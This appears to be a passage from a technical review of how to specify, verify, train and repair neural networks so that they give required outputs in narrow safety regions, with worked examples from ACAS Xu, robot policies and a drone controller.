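*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) provides a formal grammar that allows such sums. It is less clear whether version 1.0 allowed them. Ladner and colleagues list linear constraints among the things it could not express, while Roy and colleagues write that both versions have the same arithmetic operations. They may disagree because version 1.0 had no formal grammar and different tools accepted different variants of it.

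### Balls around examples

For images, the usual specification is local robustness, which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes as the most widely studied property. $D$ is then a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a labelled example. Writing this specification requires no knowledge of what the inputs mean.

A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a "stop" example stays inside the band only if $\varepsilon$ is no larger than the example's distance to the nearest edge. That distance is at most half the width, or 0.01 for the band of width 0.02, and averages 0.005 if the examples are spread evenly. A larger ball would require "stop" on some inputs where the correct output is "go".

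Small balls avoid this problem, but each covers very little. If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, 100 perfectly spaced balls of radius 0.01 can cover the band in the plane. Covering a band of the same width in five dimensions would take 100 million.

Geng and colleagues found that balls also miss real data. On MNIST, balls of radius 0.2, the largest in the verification contest, contained none of the test images. In one example, the closest training image of the same digit was 0.53 away from the reference image, but an adversarial example was 0.2 away. Any ball around the reference image large enough to include that training image would also include the adversarial example, so a better verifier would not have helped.

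### Counterexamples that an expert would accept

When a ball extends beyond the true region, a verifier can report a violation where an expert would call the network's answer correct. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They assume an expert who may accept several labels for an image, since some handwritten digits could be read as either a 1 or a 7. A counterexample is a false positive if the expert would accept the network's label for the altered image.

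Experts could not label thousands of images, so other classifiers did. For digits, a label was acceptable if at least three of nine networks chose it. By this standard, 48 of the 695 counterexamples for one digit network were false positives (6.9%). For one network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs, 12 of 615 were (1.95%). The researchers then checked these counterexamples by hand, which raised the counts to 79 for the digits (11.4%) and 35 for the photographs (5.7%).

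Their remedy is to enlarge $S$. Throughout the ball, the network may give any label that the substitute experts gave the original image. When they repeated the search on the digit network with this rule, a manual check classed 22 of 682 counterexamples (3.2%) as false positives.

This remedy is risky near a narrow safe region. If the experts accept both "stop" and "go" for an example near the edge, both answers become acceptable throughout the ball around it. With only two classes, any network then passes there, including one that has erased the safe region. It would be safer to shrink $D$, or to split it at the edge and require a single answer on each side.

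### Regions drawn from clustered data

A specifier can compute the radius from data instead of choosing it by hand. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) groups labelled examples by distance, splitting any group with more than one label until every group has a single label. Each group defines a ball around its centre. The ball's radius is the average distance of the group's examples from the centre, not the largest, because labels are less certain near the group's edge. A verifier then checks whether the network gives the group's label throughout the ball.

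For one ACAS Xu network with about 2.66 million labelled inputs, the algorithm produced 7,100 groups with several inputs and 146 with only one. The verifier checked the 40 densest groups, with a limit of 12 hours for each. It proved that 18 were safe and found counterexamples in six.

To find the counterexamples that mattered, the network's developers advised looking for ones with the same heading and speeds as nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. With that restriction, two of the six groups had no counterexamples. The experts confirmed that those in the other four were real errors but considered them borderline cases of little importance.

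This procedure tends to exclude thin regions at the start. Repeated splitting breaks them into small groups, and the method skips low-density groups to avoid false alarms. The 40 groups checked were about 0.6% of the total. On MNIST, 3,029 of the 7,553 groups contained a single image. The skipped groups are still useful as a list of places for a person to inspect or for developers to collect more data.

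A group that survives can still give the wrong region. If its examples all lie along a stretch of the band longer than about 0.04, their average distance from the centre exceeds 0.01, so the ball crosses the edges of the band. If the data contains no examples from the band, a group of "go" examples may span it, and the procedure would then propose "go" as the required answer there. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that a network and a group can give the same wrong label when the data is unrepresentative.

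The distance measure also affects how much of the region a proof covers. The ACAS Xu groups were based on straight-line (L2) distance, but the verifier could handle only L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. An L1 ball fits inside an L2 ball of the same radius, so a proof for the L1 ball is valid for that part of the L2 ball, which in five dimensions is only about 5% of its volume.

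*Targeted robustness* is a weaker requirement that forbids one particular output in $D$. For example, a car's vision system must never confuse red and green lights, but its developers might tolerate it mistaking green for yellow. With several possible outputs, an oversized $D$ is less harmful under this requirement. If a ball around "strong right" inputs extends into a "weak right" area, forbidding "strong left" is still sensible throughout the ball. With only two outputs, forbidding one is the same as requiring the other, so targeted robustness loses this advantage.

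### Regions described by active neurons

The states of a network's ReLU units can also define $D$. For any input, each unit is either on, with a positive output, or off, with an output of zero. An *activation pattern* specifies the states of some units and leaves the rest free, and $D$ is the set of inputs that produce those states. This set can be large and irregular, even though its description is a list of units and their states. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that automatically finds activation patterns that imply a chosen output.

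Geng and colleagues compared patterns against balls on a two-dimensional slice of ACAS Xu. The slice covers head-on encounters where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and no time is left before the aircraft lose vertical separation. The table shows how much of the irregular "weak left" region each kind of specification covered.

| How they chose $D$ | Share of the "weak left" region covered |
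|---|---|
| Balls around three reference points | 4.23% |
| Patterns learned separately from the three points and their surroundings | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern with unnecessary units freed | 32.43% |

To learn a pattern from many inputs, the algorithm fixes a unit's state only if a large enough share of the inputs, such as 99%, produce that state. The method in the last row of the table adds a step called coarsening. The algorithm frees one unit at a time, which can only enlarge $D$, and uses a verifier to check whether every matching input still gets the right class. If the proof fails, the algorithm fixes the unit again. On an MNIST network, coarsening reduced the pattern for the digit 0 from 751 fixed units to 480 and raised its coverage of unseen zeros from 71.5% to 98.8%. This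 took 751 calls to the verifier, while a version that freed random groups of units took 33 calls and reached 93.0% coverage.

The best pattern still missed two-thirds of the "weak left" region, and patterns can cover an even smaller share of a thin region. The two-unit network for the band computes $w/2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$. Its units switch at $x_1 = 0$, not at the edges of the band. If either unit is on, the matching inputs include both "go" and "stop" points. The only pattern that guarantees "stop" has both units off, and it covers only the centre line. In the four-unit network with the flat-topped score, the pattern with the first two units on and the last two off covers the entire flat top. Both networks can classify the band perfectly, so a pattern's coverage depends on how the network represents the region.

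The 99% rule can also exclude a thin region entirely. If less than 1% of all "stop" examples come from the band, the pattern can fix units in states that no input in the band produces.

A more basic problem is that this approach uses the network to define its own test. A verified pattern shows that the network gives the right answer to inputs it processes in a certain way, but not to inputs in the intended region that it processes differently, which is where an erased region would show up. Retraining can also change what each unit responds to, so a pattern may not carry over to the repaired network. Patterns are therefore better suited to extending a proof around known good examples than to stating a safety requirement.

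### Distance that depends on direction

An ordinary ball allows equally large changes in every direction, though a thin region can be 0.02 across and 2 long. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, count a change as unsafe to the extent that it heads towards an example of another class. For an example $x$, a change $\delta$ and contrary examples $\tilde x$, their measure is

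$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{\tilde x}\ \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle,\, 0)}{\tfrac12\,\|\tilde x - x\|}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde x - x}{\|\tilde x - x\|}.$$

Here $u$ is the direction from $x$ to the contrary example, and $\langle\delta,u\rangle$ is how far the change $\delta$ moves the input in that direction. The factor of one half is a rule of thumb, based on the idea that the class changes somewhere before the contrary example. If the limit on $d$ is 1, the allowed inputs are exactly those at least as close to $x$ as to any of the listed contrary examples.

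This measure can suit a thin region very well. If a "stop" example is at the centre of the square and "go" examples are directly to its left and right, at $x_1 = \pm 0.015$, the measure allows $x_1$ to change by up to 0.0075 either way and puts no limit on $x_2$. The one "stop" example then covers 75% of the band, whereas a ball that stayed inside the band could cover at most 1%.

The result depends heavily on where the contrary examples are. If the "go" examples are at $\pm 0.05$ instead, the allowed strip reaches 0.025 on each side and overruns the band. A "go" example at $(0.015, 0.5)$ is just as close to the edge, but it is almost directly above the centre, so it limits vertical movement and barely restricts horizontal movement. In a space with many dimensions, few examples are likely to lie directly across a thin region from each other, so a developer might have to create "go" examples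 there.

If someone knew the correct class of every input, the true distance to the edge could replace the rule of thumb, but knowing every correct class would already solve the classification problem. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that, with the true distance, a perfectly correct classifier would always satisfy the requirement at a limit of 1.

The practical version was tested on ImageNet with 150 kinds of image damage, such as blur and noise. One threshold allowed most of them while excluding changes of class. Limits on the largest pixel change could not separate the damage from the changes of class. The test is less informative about thin regions, because each change of class replaced one photograph with an entirely different one instead of making a small step across the region's edge.

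### Conservative concepts

With any of these forms, someone has to decide how far $D$ should extend beyond the known examples. A *conservative concept* is a simple rule that covers the known positive examples and as few other cases as possible. *Conservative concept boundary*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes this idea.

The article's example is a hidden rule about numbers, where 3, 5, 13 and 19 are known members and 4, 14 and 28 are known non-members. "All odd numbers" is simple and fits the examples, but it also includes −1 and enormous numbers unlike any of them. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" has nine members, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" has seven but is slightly more complicated. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the tightest rule, but it isn't simple and would never accept a new case. A region made of tiny balls around training examples has much the same problems.

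A heavy penalty for false positives isn't enough to make an ordinary classifier choose a narrow rule, though a reader commented that this approach sounded like such a classifier. In the number example, "all odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven examples, so no penalty on mistakes, however heavy, would favour a narrower rule. Arbital's concern is the cases that nobody thought to include as negative examples. The designers of a burrito-making AI would rather show it a few good burritos and have it stay close to them than list every possible poison.

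Drawing the boundary tightly around the wrong class can make a system less safe. Suppose the outermost "stop" examples are at $x_1 = \pm 0.008$ and the nearest "go" examples are at $\pm 0.015$. A tight boundary around the "stop" examples leaves out 20% of the band in which the robot must stop. If the tight boundaries go around the "go" examples instead, and the robot stops everywhere else, it stops throughout the band and also stops unnecessarily on 0.5% of the square. For a narrow safe region, the tight boundaries should therefore go around the cases where the system may depart from the safe behaviour.

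That choice can become expensive when there are many inputs and few examples. If $n$ examples are spread evenly over a box-shaped region in $d$ dimensions, the tightest box around them covers on average

$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^d$$

of its volume. Nine examples cover 80% in one dimension but only 33% in five. A robot that moved only inside the tightest box would stop on two-thirds of the inputs where it should keep going. For an aircraft, an unnecessary turn may itself be dangerous, so neither class is a safe default everywhere.

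Arbital suggests having the system flag unusual cases for a person to judge before it acts, but a collision-avoidance system has no time to wait for an answer. The article also warns that a powerful system searching for extreme solutions might find a dangerous case that still counts as conservative. "Simple" also needs a definition, because whether "prime" is a simple rule depends on which concepts the learner already has.

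### What each form requires

Only people can decide whether $D$ is the region they meant, and this is easiest when $D$ is defined by limits on quantities that experts understand. For a thin region defined by such quantities, boxes and linear inequalities are the best choice, even if many conditions are needed. No form works as well for images, and the data-based methods below need known examples from both sides of the region's edge. Language models also raise the problem of rules written in ordinary words, which a later section covers.

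| Form | What the specifier has to supply | Can a machine check the network against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Box | A lower and an upper limit for every input | Yes, in the standard language |
| Linear inequalities | The slope and position of each edge | Yes, if the tool accepts them |
| Ball | A correctly labelled example, a distance measure and a radius | Yes, for common distance measures |
| Data cluster | Many labelled examples, a distance measure and an expert to judge the counterexamples | Yes, although Gopinath and colleagues could check only part of each ACAS Xu cluster |
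| Activation pattern | A trained network and examples of the class | Yes, on smaller networks; VNN-LIB 2.0 can refer to hidden units |
| Direction-dependent distance | Labelled examples directly across each edge | In principle, because the limits are linear, but Muthukumar and colleagues' settings give up to 49,950 of them per ImageNet image |
| Conservative concept | Known good cases, a definition of "simple" and a decision about which class to keep small | Only after someone has turned it into one of the other forms |

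## Training, constraining and repairing a network so that the region holds

A network trained only on examples that respect a limit can still violate it. In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed this with two robot policies, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a two-armed robot. For each of four simulated tasks, they set the position limits of the 12 arm joints to the smallest and largest values in the training demonstrations, so every demonstration was within the limits. After fine-tuning, π0.5 stayed within them for an average of 51% of its steps and Fast-WAM for 23%. With a limit on each joint's speed as well, the figures were 48% and 20%.

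When placing a shoe, Fast-WAM succeeded 93% of the time but was within the position limits on only 6% of its steps, so the task success rate hid the problem. Some of the violations may be tiny, because the count ignores their size and many of the limits are exactly zero. A step also counts as safe only if all 12 joints are within their limits. If each joint stayed within its limits 95% of the time, independently of the others, only 54% of steps would be safe. The tests used the same kinds of situation as the training data, so unfamiliar inputs are not the main explanation for the violations.

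### A ring of states labelled unsafe

Safe demonstrations contain no examples of where a system must not go. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, add such examples artificially. They learn a *control barrier function*, a score $h$ that is zero or more on a set of states in which the controller can always keep the system. Their method has three steps:

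1. Draw a ball around each demonstrated state. Together, the balls form the demonstrated area.
2. Surround this area with a thin ring, sample points from the ring and label them all unsafe.
3. Find a smooth $h$ that is at least $\gamma_s$ at the demonstrated states and at most $-\gamma_u$ at the ring samples. At each demonstrated state, the demonstrator's own action must also keep $h$ from falling too fast.

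The ring keeps the learned safe set inside the demonstrated area. If every point of the ring is within $\epsilon$ of a sample, and $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then throughout the ring

$$h(x) \le -\gamma_u + L\epsilon,$$

which is negative when $\epsilon < \gamma_u/L$. Some ring states may really be safe, but labelling them unsafe only makes the safe set smaller.

A thin region may be too narrow for the score to fall from $\gamma_s$ to $-\gamma_u$, which takes a distance of at least $(\gamma_s+\gamma_u)/L$. Lindemann and colleagues therefore drop the requirement $h \ge \gamma_s$ for demonstrated states closer to the ring than that. In a band of width $w$ with the ring on both sides, the requirement still applies somewhere only if $w/2 \ge (\gamma_s+\gamma_u)/L$. With a width of 0.02 and both margins at 0.05, the values they used in simulation, $L$ must be at least 10, and every point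 in the ring must then have a sample within 0.005 of it. With a smaller $L$, no demonstrated state has to count as safe, and the method no longer guarantees a non-empty safe set.

Sampling a whole ring is often impractical, so their program relabels the outermost demonstrated states as unsafe. It treats a state as outermost if few other states have it among their 200 nearest neighbours. In driving simulator tests, they chose the cut-off so that 40% of the safe states were relabelled. The new labels deliberately conflict with the demonstrations, since the demonstrator had passed through those states safely.

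Yang and Sibai (2025) criticise these labels in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. In a pendulum-balancing task, the program marked states near the upright goal position as unsafe. In a second test, a robot that could move in any direction had to get past an obstacle. With the relabelled data it never hit the obstacle, but it reached its goal in only 9.8% of runs, compared with 86.2% when the labels were correct.

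Too many unsafe labels can also cause accidents. A simulated car with a fixed speed collided in 69% of runs. A car that cannot stop must be able to keep moving within its safe set, which may not be possible if the set is too small or in the wrong place. Lindemann and colleagues note that meeting all of their conditions may be impossible in practice.

Another method that Yang and Sibai tested simulates unlikely actions from each demonstrated state and labels the resulting states unsafe. Where the demonstrations were dense, some of these states overlapped with states labelled safe. Their own method needs a reference controller that pursues the task but ignores safety. If this controller would enter a state that the expert avoids, the state is probably unsafe. Their method reduced the car's collision rate to 1.8%, but a simulated quadrotor still crashed in 17.1% of runs, compared with 1.5% when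 the labels were correct. The method also mislabels states that the expert avoided for reasons other than safety.

### Safety-domain training

If someone can specify the region, training can use the specification directly instead of guessing labels near its edge. Lechner and colleagues call this *safety-domain training*. It uses $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $k$ safety domains $(D_j, z_j)$, where $D_j$ is a set of inputs and $z_j$ the required answer on it. The objective is

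$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal L\big(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^k \max_{x\in D_j}\mathcal L\big(z_j, f_\theta(x)\big).$$

The first term is the average loss on the data. The second is the average worst-case loss on the domains, weighted by $\lambda$. If the domains are small balls around the training examples and the first term is dropped, minimizing this objective is adversarial training.

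Training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of domains.
2. Calculate the average loss on the examples and $\lambda$ times the average worst-case loss on the domains.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the sum.
4. Calculate the largest worst-case loss over all the domains, called the *safety bound*.
5. Repeat for at least a minimum number of rounds, and until the safety bound is no more than a threshold $\delta$.

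The guarantee depends on how the program calculates the worst-case loss. A search can miss the worst input, so it cannot prove that the region holds. An upper bound on the loss, calculated from the range of values each unit can take, holds for every input in the domain. With log loss and a single required class, an upper bound below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ proves that the network gives that class everywhere in the domain.

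Step 5 of the published pseudocode should use "or" instead of "and". As written, the loop continues while the number of rounds is below the minimum *and* the safety bound is above $\delta$, so it stops as soon as either condition fails and could return a network whose safety bound is still above $\delta$.

### Testing the theorem

Lechner and colleagues prove that the expected loss inside the domains is no greater than the expected loss outside them:

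$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L \mid x\in\textstyle\bigcup_j D_j\big] \le \mathbb E\big[\mathcal L \mid x\notin\textstyle\bigcup_j D_j\big].$$

Inside a domain, they assume that the data label equals the required one, so the loss is at most $\delta$. Outside, they argue that the loss is at least $\delta$, because they also assume that the expected loss on new data is at least the training loss and that the training loss is at least $\delta$.

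The theorem's last assumption is about the total objective, but the proof needs it to hold for the data term alone. Suppose $\delta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$, the worst-case term is 0.1 and the data term is 0.04. The total is 0.14, so the assumption holds. But if 20% of the data lies inside the domains with an average loss of 0.08, the other 80% has an average loss of 0.03, and the theorem's conclusion is false. Requiring the data term to be at least $\delta$ fixes this. The average loss over all the data is then at least $\delta$ and the average inside is at most $\delta$, so the average outside must be at least $\delta$.

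Even when corrected, the theorem only compares two parts of the input space for one network, so it does not show that the domains caused the errors outside them. Lechner and colleagues make that causal claim in a separate result, that the added errors tend to occur near the domains' edges. They assume that the loss at a point does not depend on examples more than a distance $K$ away, and that retraining without the domains would not change the loss. Under these assumptions, the loss can increase only at points within $K$ of a domain.

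The printed formula puts such points *at least* $K$ away from every point in the domains, which reverses the conclusion. If corrected, it would mean that the network is most likely to get worse on "go" inputs just outside a narrow "stop" region. However, the distance assumption is strong for a neural network, since it uses the same weights to process inputs that are far apart.

### Results on the robot

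Lechner and colleagues tested this on their gesture-controlled robot. Once a person has switched the robot on, a network takes 541 distance readings from a laser scanner and chooses one of seven movements. There were 240 safety domains, each for a different forward-facing ray. In each level 2 domain, the reading for one ray is at most 0.2 metres and the other 540 readings can be up to 3 metres, so the domain is narrow in one input and wide in the rest. For any input in the domain, the network must choose to stay or move backwards.

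| Safety level | Scans on which forward movement is forbidden | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | Three neighbouring rays read at most 0.2 m, the others up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | One ray reads at most 0.2 m, the others up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | One ray reads at most 0.2 m, the others up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The unconstrained network completed every scenario, but an attack could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres away. The other three networks were provably immune to this, but none of them could get down a narrow hallway or around a group of boxes. At levels 1 and 2, the failures happened only while the robot was moving forward, close to the edges of the domains. This agrees with the corrected result about distance.

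Accuracy on the training data did not reveal the damage at level 1, where it was 99.7%, slightly better than the unconstrained network's 98.8%. The collapse at level 3 may come partly from the way the program bounds the loss. Level 3 differs from level 2 only in letting the other rays range up to 4 metres instead of 3, and bounds over a larger box are usually looser. With only seven scenarios, the difference between five and four completions means little, but the fall from seven to none is clear.

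### When labels conflict with a safety domain

The theorem assumes that no training label contradicts a domain. Suppose instead that a domain requires "stop", but $c$ training examples at its worst point have the label "go". If the network gives "stop" a probability of $p$ at that point, the part of the objective that depends on $p$ is

$$-\frac{\lambda}{k}\ln p - \frac cn \ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at

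$$p = \frac{\lambda/k}{\lambda/k + c/n}.$$

"Stop" is the more probable answer only if $\lambda/k > c/n$. With one domain and 50 conflicting labels among 10,000 examples, any $\lambda$ above 0.005 is enough, and $\lambda = 1$ gives "stop" a probability of 99.5%. But the objective averages over the domains, so adding more of them reduces the weight of each one. With 240 domains, as on the robot, $\lambda$ has to exceed 1.2. At $\lambda = 1$, the probability of "stop" falls to 45%, so the network outputs "go".

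Scattering the conflicting labels through the domain does not help, because the worst-case term depends only on the lowest probability of "stop" anywhere in the domain. Once the probability is low at one point, a flexible network can lower it as far at the other conflicting points without changing the worst-case term, and so fit their labels better. In the formula, $c$ therefore becomes the total number of conflicting labels in the domain.

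A threshold $\delta$ on the safety bound requires a larger $\lambda$. The bound can reach $\delta$ only if

$$\frac{\lambda}{k} \ge \frac{c/n}{e^\delta - 1}.$$

For $\delta = 0.1$, this means $\lambda$ must be at least 0.048 with one domain and 11.4 with 240. If $\lambda$ is lower, the corrected training loop never ends, so the developer can at least see that something is wrong.

Conflicting labels also reverse the theorem's conclusion. With one domain and $\lambda = 1$, each of the 50 conflicting examples has a loss of about 5.3. If they make up half the examples in the domain, the average loss there is about 2.7, even though the network meets the specification. A developer who judged this network by its fit to the data would conclude it fails inside the domain. These calculations also assume that the network can change its output freely at the domain's edge. If its slope is limited, correctly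 labelled "go" examples just outside the domain lower $p$ further.

### Correcting the output in a final layer

A developer can avoid this balancing by adding a final layer that corrects the output before the system acts on it, so that the limits hold regardless of what the network has learned.

The policies that Ma and colleagues tested start from random noise and turn it into a movement in several small steps. Their method shortens any step that would cross a limit. If the current point is $x$, the proposed step is $d$ and the limits are $a_i^\top x \le b_i$, the longest allowed multiple of the step is

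$$\alpha = \min_{i:\,a_i^\top d>0}\frac{b_i - a_i^\top x}{a_i^\top d}.$$

The layer takes the whole step if $\alpha \ge 1$ and otherwise stops at the limit. If the starting point is within the limits, every later point is too. All executed steps were safe. With position limits, the average success rate was 80% for π0.5 and 82% for Fast-WAM, compared with 75% and 83% without the layer.

Training has to take the correction into account. Ma and colleagues kept the layer in place but adjusted the weights as if the amount of shortening did not depend on the network's output. On the shoe task with position and speed limits, every step was still safe, but success fell from 98% to 3%. On an easier task with only position limits, success fell from 97% to 95%. Once a step reaches a limit, making it longer changes nothing, so the network has to learn to turn the step along the limit.

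This method needs the set of safe outputs to have a simple shape, ideally a convex one. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) allows the safe outputs to form several separate polyhedra. A second network estimates which polyhedron is closest to the proposed output, and the final layer moves the output to the nearest point in that polyhedron. If the second network chooses badly, the resulting action may be poor but is still safe. The guarantee requires that, for every input, at least one polyhedron is non-empty.

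Chung and Kousik trained a controller to imitate a simple rule for pushing an object along a line. An unconstrained network imitated the rule almost perfectly, with an average squared error of 0.000008, but from some states it pushed the object out of the safe region. The rule therefore conflicted with the specification. Repairing the network made it safe but raised the error to 0.8. A constrained network was safe from the start and had an error of 0.3, so at least 0.5 of the repaired network's error was avoidable.

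The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of how each action changes the system's state. With an unverified learned safe set, 0.667% of trajectories broke the safety limits.

### A drone at a narrow bend

Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, tested a final layer on a simulated drone in narrow mazes. A planner with a map covers the route with overlapping cells. At each moment, the accelerations that keep the drone in its current cell form an ellipse. If $v$ is the centre and $M$ a matrix that describes the shape, the ellipse contains every acceleration $u$ for which

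$$g(u) = (u-v)^\top M(u-v) \le 1.$$

The layer starts at $v$ and moves towards the network's proposal $u_{\text{NN}}$ in ten steps:

$$u^{(\ell+1)} = u^{(\ell)} - \gamma_\ell\Big[u^{(\ell)} - u_{\text{NN}} + 2m\,g(u^{(\ell)})^{k_\ell-1}M\big(u^{(\ell)}-v\big)\Big].$$

The difference $u^{(\ell)} - u_{\text{NN}}$ moves the result towards the proposal, and the last term moves it back towards the centre. As the exponent $k_\ell$ increases from step to step, the last term acts mostly near the edge. Findeisen and colleagues prove that every step stays inside the ellipse if the weight $m$ is large enough and the step size $\gamma_\ell$ small enough, and give formulas for both. If the ellipse is a circle of radius 1 and the proposal is a distance $r > 1$ from the centre, the first step covers $1/r$ of the way and lands on the circle. A long, thin ellipse needs smaller steps, so after ten of them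 the result may still be some distance from the closest safe acceleration.

The table shows results from 108 flights for each combination. The flights that neither arrived nor touched a wall ran out of time.

| Layer during training | Layer in flight | Arrivals and wall contacts, 10,000 training examples | Arrivals and wall contacts, about 83,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 102 and 0 | 96 and 0 |
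| Yes | No | 78 and 6 | 72 and 0 |
| No | Yes | 60 and 0 | 102 and 0 |
| No | No | 90 and 0 | 102 and 0 |

All six contacts happened at the same left turn. The network kept accelerating when it should have braked, and without the layer the drone hit the far wall. With the same weights and the layer switched on, the drone braked and reached its goal. On 72 more mazes, a policy trained without the layer hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. Adding the layer prevented all 18 contacts, but fewer flights reached the goal.

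In one of those slower failures, the layer stopped the drone before the bend. The sensor readings then stayed the same, so the network kept producing the same output and the layer kept reducing it to zero. With little data, training with the layer helped avoid such stalls, but the network then did worse without the layer. Safety alone is also a weak result, since before any training the layer prevented every wall contact but no drone reached its goal.

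The guarantee covers only the motion that the model predicts, so a gust of wind could still push the drone out of its cell. The safe region also comes from the map, not from the network. In general, a final layer can enforce a narrow region only if the system can detect when an input is inside it. For the band, a rule that outputs "stop" whenever $|x_1| \le 0.01$ would enforce the region without any training, but no such rule exists for a stop gesture in a camera image.

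### Training on proved bounds

Instead of correcting outputs, training can reduce a loss that reaches zero only when the specification provably holds. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, divide the input space into cells and calculate a lower bound $\underline f(q)$ and an upper bound $\overline f(q)$ on the network's output in each cell $q$. For the band, with a required score of at least $m$ inside and at most $-m$ outside, their approach would give the loss

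$$\sum_{q\ \text{inside}}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(m-\underline f(q)\big)+\sum_{q\ \text{outside}}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\overline f(q)+m\big).$$

Each term is the largest violation that the bounds allow in one cell. If the total is zero, the network meets the specification for every input in every cell, including inputs far from any training example. A positive total may mean only that the bounds are too loose, so the program keeps splitting the cells with the largest violations. Kong and colleagues prove that the loss of any network that meets the constraints by some margin falls to zero as the cells shrink, provided the bounds also tighten. They do not prove that training will find such a network.

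They use the method to prove that a randomly disturbed system will probably reach a goal without entering an unsafe area. The network learns a score that is never negative and falls on average as the system moves. The score is at most 1 at the start and at least $\beta$ in the unsafe area. The system then succeeds with probability at least $1 - 1/\beta$, which is 95% if $\beta = 20$.

Thin regions require small cells. If the score must change sign within a strip 0.005 wide at each edge of the band, a uniform grid of squares with sides of 0.005 has 160,000 cells, and a grid with the same spacing in five dimensions has about $10^{13}$. Splitting only the cells that need it avoids most of this work, but Kong and colleagues still found a practical limit at about five dimensions.

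For larger problems, the method uses random samples instead. With high confidence, the constraints then hold everywhere except on a set of inputs with small total probability. A narrow region could lie entirely within that set unless the samples came from the region itself.

Training on bounds can also reduce accuracy. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) compared it with adversarial training in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, using small balls around training images. Networks trained on bounds had error rates on unaltered images that were up to 25 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10 and up to 35 points higher on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in many classes. They also made more errors under attack in most of the tests. Newer methods may do better.

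De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested the effect of a narrow gap by moving two concentric spheres closer together while keeping the robustness radius fixed. The disadvantage of training on bounds grew to about 30 percentage points on unaltered inputs and 35 under attack. They attribute this to ReLU units that could be either on or off within that radius of an input, since the bounds are loosest for those units. A developer who applies the bounds only inside a narrow region, rather than around every training example, may lose less accuracy overall. But the robot's results show that even this can damage behaviour just outside the region.

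### Repairing a trained network

If a network already works well apart from one region, a developer may prefer to repair it. The usual method is a loop:

1. A verifier searches the region for a counterexample. If it proves that there is none, the repair is finished.
2. The program adds the counterexample to a list, together with the required output.
3. Training resumes until the network is right on every listed counterexample. Ordinary training examples help to preserve its behaviour elsewhere.
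4. The program returns to step 1 with the new network.

The loop of verification and retraining may never end. Suppose a classifier outputs "stop" when $|x_1| \le a$, where $a$ starts at 0.002 and the required band extends to 0.01. If the verifier always returns the point halfway between $a$ and 0.01, and retraining raises $a$ just enough to include it, the uncovered strip halves each round but never disappears. One round is enough if the verifier instead returns the worst violation, at 0.01.

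Repeated retraining on counterexamples must eventually end if every retrained network scores at least $m$ on all the listed counterexamples and has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$. Any new counterexample is then at least $m/L$ away from all the earlier ones, and only a finite number of such points fit in a bounded region. With $m/L = 0.0035$, the band in the plane can hold at most about 4,900 of them. For a band of the same width in five dimensions, the limit is about 4 trillion, which is too large to be useful in practice. The argument assumes that retraining always succeeds, which may be impossible if the network must also fit conflicting labels.

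Chung and Kousik warn of a "whac-a-mole" problem, in which fixing some inputs breaks others. They describe a loop for repairing a network that scores which states and actions are safe. Earlier researchers used an approximate check that sometimes reported violations where none existed, and training on these false counterexamples shrank the safe set unnecessarily. Chung and Kousik check each counterexample exactly and, if it is false, improve the verifier instead of changing the network. Their loop finished after 113 rounds, compared with 444 for the earlier method, and the resulting safe set was three times larger. False counterexamples could do even more damage to a thin safe set, which might vanish and would still satisfy both properties the verifier checks.

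Bauer-Marquart and colleagues used a counterexample loop to repair ACAS Xu networks. They reported that it produced verified networks more often than comparable methods, without reducing accuracy. However, the box for property 2 is so small that a repair could spoil a surrounding area 10 times as large and lower overall accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

*Local repair* limits such side effects by adding a correction that is zero outside a chosen area. For property 2, the correction depends only on the distance $\rho$ to the intruder, the aircraft's own speed $v$ and the intruder's speed $u$. It needs four ReLU units, again written as $R$:

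$$b = R\left(1 - \frac{R(55{,}947.691-\rho)}{g_1} - \frac{R(1{,}145-v)}{g_2} - \frac{R(u-60)}{g_3}\right).$$

The function $b$ is 1 everywhere in the box and falls to zero within distances $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ of it. If a verifier proves that the score of "clear of conflict" is never more than $H$ above the next-highest score in the box, subtracting slightly more than $Hb$ from that score makes the property true. Inputs beyond the narrow border keep their original outputs.

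But inside the box, a large correction could give "clear of conflict" the lowest score, making it the chosen advisory even where the lookup table gives a turn. Property 2 allows this, so the specification would also have to state which advisories should stay the same. A narrower border reduces the side effects outside the box but makes the score steeper.

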